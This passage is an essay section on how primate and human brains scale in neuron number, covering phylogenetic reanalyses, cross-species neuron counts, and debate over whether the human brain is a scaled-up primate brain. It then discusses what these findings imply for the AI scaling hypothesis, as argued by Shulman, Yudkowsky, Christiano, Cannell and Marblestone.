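The claim about body size has weaker support. The men's brains were only about 10% heavier than the 1,362 g that Azevedo and colleagues calculated for a 75 kg primate, but this close match depends on leaving out the great apes. The researchers report that adding them lowers the expected brain mass for a 70 kg body from 1,247 g to 557 g and raises the expected body mass for a human-sized brain from 77 kg to 216 kg.

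They argue that the great apes are the exceptions because in most primates, including humans, the brain is about 2% of body mass. Gorillas and orangutans have brains of about 500 g, which is about 1% of a 50 kg body and less than 0.5% of a typical male gorilla's body mass. Large males gain social dominance, so selection could have enlarged ape bodies without enlarging their brains to match. If so, a trend line that includes great apes underestimates the brain size expected for humans.

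Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) used a different statistical approach and got a very different answer. (This is Ian Miller, not the Miller of the chimpanzee cell counts.) Their paper, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, used data on 225 living primate species and 10 extinct hominins (humans' relatives since the split from chimpanzees). They measured brain size as the volume inside the skull and predicted it from female body mass and place in the family tree. The prediction for humans was 438 ml. The human value they used was 1,478 ml, 3.4 times the prediction.

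That human value is somewhat high because it comes from 66 fossil skulls. The same paper uses 1,268 ml for modern human brains, which gives an excess of about 190%, still far above 10%.

Related species are not independent evidence, and phylogenetic comparative methods allow for this by expecting close relatives to deviate from the trend in similar ways. In simplified form, the prediction for humans is

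predicted brain size = value on the trend line + weighted average of relatives' deviations from the line,

with the largest weights on the closest relatives. Chimpanzees and gorillas therefore strongly influence the human prediction. In the 2009 calculation, great apes had no influence at all.

Miller and colleagues also object to including humans in the regression used to judge them, because an extreme point pulls the line towards itself and so looks less extreme. In their own analysis, for example, Neanderthal brains did not stand out for their body mass when the data included modern humans, but Neanderthal brains stood out clearly when modern humans were removed. This criticism appears to be mistaken for the 2009 paper, since Azevedo and colleagues say they fitted their lines to non-human primates only. The disagreement more likely comes from how the great apes were treated.

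Large ape bodies seem unlikely to be the full explanation, because human brains also seem to have become unusually large for human bodies. Miller and colleagues agree that gorillas may have small brains for their size because their bodies grew, but their fossil data show changes in the human lineage too. *Australopithecus afarensis*, an early hominin, had a brain 59% larger than predicted for its body. The excess was 121% in *Homo erectus* and 238% in modern humans. Females of *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* have the same estimated body mass, 57 kg, but the average brain volume rose from 969 to 1,478 ml.

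When the group considered only absolute brain size, ignoring body mass, humans were not an outlier. This result is weak because primate brains vary so much in size, from less than 2 ml in mouse lemurs to almost 1,500 ml in humans, that the test would miss all but the most extreme departures.

None of this refutes the claim about neurons, which concerns how many neurons a brain of a given mass contains. Miller and colleagues analysed volumes, not cell counts. When a reviewer suggested applying their methods to the neuron counts, they replied that the samples were still too small and that their findings were "not directly comparable" with the 2009 analysis. The primate neuron rule has therefore not yet been corrected for ancestry, a correction that made a large difference to the body-size comparison.

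Some of their findings even support the idea that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. The human neocortex (the outer layers that make up most of the cortex) is very large relative to the body but not relative to the rest of the brain. The cerebellum became larger relative to the rest of the brain in the ancestors of all apes, not in humans alone. The medulla is an exception because it is smaller in humans than expected from the size of the rest of the brain.

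### The prefrontal cortex

A brain could have the expected number of neurons but an unusual distribution of them. The main dispute about this distribution in humans concerns the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, which many researchers have thought expanded disproportionately in human evolution.

In 2016 Gabi and colleagues reported that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. They found no clear difference in how neurons or white matter cells are distributed from the front of the cortex to the back, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. On this view, the human prefrontal cortex grew in proportion to the rest of the cortex. Eight percent of the human cortex's 16 billion neurons is about 1.3 billion, slightly more than a capuchin has in its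 entire cortex.

Other anatomical work points to some reorganization. Herculano-Houzel's own 2009 review cites a study by Semendeferi and colleagues suggesting that area 10, at the very front of the brain, may have relatively more neurons in humans, and work by Schoenemann and colleagues on differences in prefrontal white matter volume. The 8% figure does not rule out such a local change, because one area can gain neurons while the prefrontal region's overall share stays much the same. White matter volume also depends on the length and thickness of nerve fibres, which a count of cell nuclei does not measure.

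The result also depends on where researchers draw the back edge of the prefrontal region. A border that suits a macaque brain may exclude part of the corresponding region in a human brain. The equal shares are good evidence against a several-fold increase in the proportion of prefrontal neurons, but they do not rule out a smaller one.

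## What neuron numbers say about intelligence, and the argument about AI

The neuron counts have entered the debate about AI through an argument with four steps.

1. A species' cognitive ability depends largely on how many neurons it has.
2. Humans differ from other primates mainly in having more neurons.
3. Human intelligence therefore came from enlarging an existing design.
4. Enlarging AI systems may bring comparable gains.

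The last step is close to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that AI becomes more capable mainly through larger models, more data and more computation. Counting neurons can directly show only whether humans have more of them. The rest of the argument needs evidence from animal behaviour, the structure of neurons and AI.

### Whether more neurons make a species more capable

In 2009 Herculano-Houzel argued that cognitive ability depends on the absolute number of neurons, not on body size or EQ. She relied partly on Deaner and colleagues' finding that absolute brain size best predicts cognitive performance among non-human primates. Deaner's group did not count neurons, but neuronal density is nearly constant across primates, so ranking them by brain size roughly ranks them by neuron number. For the same reason, the primate data cannot show whether the number of neurons or some other feature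 of large brains explains the better performance.

Comparisons across orders are more informative, because a heavier brain can have fewer neurons than a lighter one from another order. All the figures below come from fractionator counts. For the two birds, the last column gives the number of neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
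|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Capuchin | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Dog | 86 g | 2.3 billion | 0.53 billion |
| Raccoon | 34 g | 2.1 billion | 0.44 billion |
| Brown bear | 315 g | 9.6 billion | 0.25 billion |
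| Cat | 35 g | 1.2 billion | 0.25 billion |

In 2014, Herculano-Houzel's group published neuron counts for one adult male elephant. The elephant had three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps to control the trunk. Its cortex weighed twice as much as a human cortex but had about a third as many neurons.

The 2009 review had used the rodent rule to predict 23 billion neurons for a whole elephant brain, according to BioNumbers' *Predicted number of neurons in elephant brains*. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel recalls expecting as few as 3 billion in the cortex and 21 billion in the cerebellum. The cortical prediction was off by less than a factor of two, but the cerebellum had twelve times as many neurons as expected.

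If total neurons determined intelligence, elephants should be far more capable than humans. Supporters of the neuron-number view therefore usually point to the cortex. In 2005, Roth and Dicke had already named cortical neurons and the speed of nerve signals as the best correlates of intelligence, so the focus on the cortex was not invented only to explain away the elephant. But it leaves out about 80% of the human brain's neurons. It also makes the argument depend on the human cortical count, which fits the primate rule less well than the total does.

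Whales could still contradict the cortical version, because some older estimates gave them more cortical neurons than humans. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, withdrew an argument that relied on those estimates after the minke whale count of 3.2 billion appeared. Despite the doubts about that count, humans probably have more cortical neurons than any whale, but applying the fractionator to the species with the highest older estimates would be worthwhile.

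Crows and parrots fit the neuron-number view better. Researchers rank them among the most intelligent birds despite their small brains, and in 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues found that those brains are very densely packed with neurons. A raven has slightly more neurons in its pallium than a capuchin has in its cortex, in a brain about a quarter of the weight. Bird forebrains also lack the six layers of the mammalian cortex, so complex behaviour does not seem to require them.

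The carnivores in the table come from *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which did not test behaviour. These species would make a good test of whether intelligence depends on the number of cortical neurons. If it does, a dog should outperform a bear, even though the bear's cortex is more than three times as heavy, and a bear should do no better than a cat.

### The dispute over neuron counts as a predictor

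Much of the recent argument about neuron numbers concerns dinosaurs. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated neuron numbers from fossil skulls and proposed that large predators such as *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Caspar's group rejected this in 2024. Jensen and colleagues then criticised the rejection, and Caspar's group replied in December 2025.

According to Caspar and colleagues, Jensen's group considers the number of forebrain neurons the "best available brain‐based proxy" for cognitive performance in birds and mammals. Caspar's group objects that none of the 16 papers Jensen's group cited for this link considered neuron counts directly. Most emphasised relative brain measures, and one found an effect of cerebellum size but not of forebrain size.

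Caspar's group knows of only one study, by Sol and colleagues, that combined measured neuron numbers with a correction for shared ancestry. It found that neuron numbers predicted how readily bird species adopt new ways of feeding in the wild. Relative measures were also linked to this behaviour, so the result does not show that absolute number is the measure that matters.

The evidence within species is mixed. Experiments on guppies bred for larger brains support a link between neuron number and performance, but a study of laboratory mice found none. In humans, indirect measures of neuron number suggest a moderate effect that differs between the sexes.

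Caspar's group calculates that body mass accounts for about 90% of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among primates, and for 78% to 82% among mammals generally. Larger primates also tend to live longer and grow up more slowly, so it is hard to tell which of these traits goes with better performance. The group adds that humans have about the number of neurons expected for their body mass. This is hard to reconcile with Miller, Barton and Nunn's finding that human brains are about three times as large as expected. The discrepancy may arise partly because a threefold excess looks small on a graph whose axes run in powers of ten.

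Caspar and colleagues conclude that, even in primates, the evidence that raw neuron counts make an outstanding contribution to cognition is "ambiguous". That seems fair, but the main problem is that there have been too few tests, not that many have had negative results. Neuron number probably matters, but nobody has shown that it matters more than everything else. Both groups agree that estimates for dinosaurs are too vague to support conclusions about their cognition.

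### What a count cannot detect

Even if neuron number matters a great deal, humans could also differ from other primates in ways that a neuron count doesn't measure. Human neurons could connect differently, come in new types or follow a different learning rule without changing the count. A human brain that fits the primate scaling rule may therefore be only an enlarged primate brain, or it may also work differently.

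In 2009, Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain was not exceptional in its "cellular composition", meaning its numbers of neurons and other cells, which is a narrower claim than the phrase "scaled-up primate brain" suggests. She allowed that there might be small variations between species. She also mentioned the search for distinctive human cells, such as Von Economo neurons (large, spindle-shaped cells found in a few parts of the cortex), but cited work questioning whether they set humans apart.

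*Of mice and men* describes a difference between human and mouse cortex that counting neurons would not reveal. Lida Kanari and colleagues took digital reconstructions of real neurons from the upper layers of the cortex and placed them in virtual blocks of tissue at the density found in each species. They recorded where the neurons' branches came close enough to connect, and searched for groups in which every neuron was linked to every other. The largest groups had 13 neurons in the human model and 10 in the mouse model. The human model also had about three times as many groups, even though its neurons were further apart.

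The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the shape of human neurons, which have many more branches close to the cell body. Making the mouse neurons larger did not account for the difference.

This is limited evidence about real brains. The researchers chose connections at random from the possible contacts until each network reached the same density, and they caution against direct comparison with real circuits. They also compared humans only with mice, not with other primates such as chimpanzees or macaques. The extra branching could be common to all primates, and if so, it would not be evidence against the human brain being a scaled-up primate brain.

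### From primates to AI

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on AI, set out the evolutionary argument in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He cites Herculano-Houzel's work for the view that "brute force" explains much of what makes humans different. Human brains are more than three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and human childhoods are longer. He compares the larger brain to a larger AI model and the longer childhood to more training.

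He also explains why other animals did not do the same. Suppose half of a small mammal's young die every three months. Only about one in a thousand would survive a childhood of 30 months, so a long education would almost never be useful. Humans were large and long-lived, and language and technology gave them far more to learn from each other, so bigger brains and longer childhoods became worthwhile. AI developers don't face this mortality, and the cost of a training run rises roughly in proportion to its length.

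Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains human intelligence differently. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Christiano, he asked why hominids became so intelligent when elephants and dinosaurs did not. If brain size were enough, he argued, the largest animals should have become intelligent faster. He concluded that hominids started with better algorithms, meaning ways of processing information that benefited more from each increase in brain size. He also expected that hominid brain circuitry changed in many other ways as brains grew, and said that human abilities were "not just scaled-up chimpstuff".

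Shulman used the neuronal scaling rules to reply in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a later discussion in the same series. He suggested that primates had better hardware, but not necessarily better software. They have more neurons per gram of brain, and signals travel shorter distances in a compact brain. He also guessed that an elephant or an orca benefits perhaps four to ten times less from intelligence than a human does, because it has no hands and fewer ways to use intelligence. Shulman leaned towards thinking that size, experience and motivation explain most of the difference, but said this was "not cleanly and conclusively shown".

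The scaling rules are most useful to the AI argument because they explain how primates could add neurons without a disproportionate increase in brain size, and so why a primate might reach human-level intelligence before an elephant did. They don't rule out the possibility that better algorithms also contributed.

Yudkowsky makes this point himself. He rightly objects that a method which detects only neuron numbers and energy use cannot show that the human brain is remarkable only for its size, because it could not detect a difference in algorithms. He considers the failure of large dinosaurs to become intelligent better evidence, since it reflects how much their brains gained from growing. But evolution enlarges a brain only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and both depend on diet, predators and hands as well as on algorithms. Caspar's group notes that some dinosaur lineages kept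 small brains through roughly 150 million years as warm-blooded animals. Since they never evolved large brains, we can learn little from their history about what a large brain could have done.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked why AI could not already have had an equivalent improvement, perhaps with the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the standard method for training them. If it has, enlarging AI systems could work well even if Yudkowsky is right about evolution.

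Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that the change from chimpanzees to humans was mostly an increase in brain size. Shulman puts the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability among living people at 0.25 to 0.3, and estimates that doubling brain size would raise ability by about two standard deviations. By a similar extrapolation, Christiano put chimpanzees about four standard deviations below humans, equivalent to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky replied that people with an IQ of 40 may mostly have damaged brains, not smaller versions of a typical one.

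This extrapolation is also problematic because a correlation between people may reflect health, genes or upbringing, and because differences within a species need not follow the pattern seen between species. Among mice, for example, those with larger brains did not have more neurons.

### Culture and rewards

Jacob Cannell, founder of the computing company Vast.ai, gives culture an even larger role than Shulman does. *A Decade Later* (2025) recounts his 2015 argument that the brain is a general-purpose learning system, not a collection of specialised modules set by genes. In later online discussions, he described the human brain as a standard primate brain made larger, and credited language and culture with the rest of the difference between humans and other animals. He argued that a human raised by animals would be just a smart animal. Language lets people learn from the experience of many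 generations instead of a single lifetime.

If Cannell is right, part of the jump from apes to humans came from beginning to accumulate knowledge through culture, and making language models larger would not repeat that gain. These models learn from human writing, so they already start with much of this knowledge, though larger models may use it better.

Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and formerly worked at Google DeepMind, thinks AI researchers have neglected the brain's loss functions. A loss function measures the error that a system learns to reduce. In *Adam Marblestone*, he told Patel of his "hunch" that the brain's loss functions are unusually important. AI developers favour simple ones, such as how badly a model predicts the next word. The brain may have evolved many, for different regions at different stages of development.

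Marblestone draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the cortex to a neural network before training. Evolution set the steering part's rules, which might make a person flinch at a small, dark thing moving quickly towards them. The learning part learns to predict the flinch and can then connect it with the word "spider".

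Marblestone's main evidence is that the steering regions contain many more unusual cell types than the cortex, as one would expect if evolution had wired them in detail. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that these regions explain why humans learn so well. He also accepts that the cortex grew. When Patel asked whether Herculano-Houzel's work implied that the primate cortex had become easier to scale up, Marblestone answered "Maybe, maybe" and said he did not know the subject deeply.

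His view, if correct, would mostly weaken the inference from brains to AI. If a large cortex is useful because evolution also supplied good rewards to train it, an AI model with a simple loss function might benefit less from being larger. However, language models trained mainly to predict text have already improved a great deal with size.

### How far the analogy goes

Synapses, the connections between neurons, are a closer match than neurons to the parameters of an AI model, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets. The number of synapses per neuron varies. *Of mice and men* gives densities that work out to about 46,000 synapses per neuron in the human temporal cortex and 19,000 in the mouse's. Comparing neuron numbers therefore understates the difference in connections between these two species. Even the match between synapses and parameters is rough, because real neurons process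 signals in ways that the units of an artificial network do not.

The primate rule also relates the number of neurons to brain mass, not to performance. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a rule for how much hardware a model needs as its parameters increase. Such a rule would help estimate costs, but not how much better the larger model performs.

AI researchers have measured performance directly. Their scaling laws typically have the form

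error = k × (computation)^(−b)

where k and b are constants fitted to the results, and the error is usually how badly a model predicts text. In the experiments that Shulman cites, researchers kept the design of the model fixed while they increased its size. Evolution provides no such experiment, because brain size, childhood, social life and probably wiring all changed together.

These laws predated GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and Cotra notes that they predicted its performance. In 2021 Shulman said that they had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude, which made him confident about the next couple but not about another ten. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* compares larger neural networks with scaled-up primate brains, but it also relies mainly on results from AI. These results are much better evidence of what a larger model will do than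 primate brains are.

However, a drop in error does not show exactly how much a model's ability has improved. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would not be terribly surprised if GPT-4's benchmark scores stayed on trend but it did not seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep improving along with the benchmarks, and he was right about GPT-4.

Yudkowsky also suggested that AI could provide evidence about human evolution. If models like GPT-3 stopped improving until someone found a new architecture, he would think it more likely that humans differ in kind from their last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Language models have instead become far more capable, which counts somewhat against his view. But developers have changed training methods and data as well as model size, so this progress doesn't show how much the models would have improved through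 size alone.
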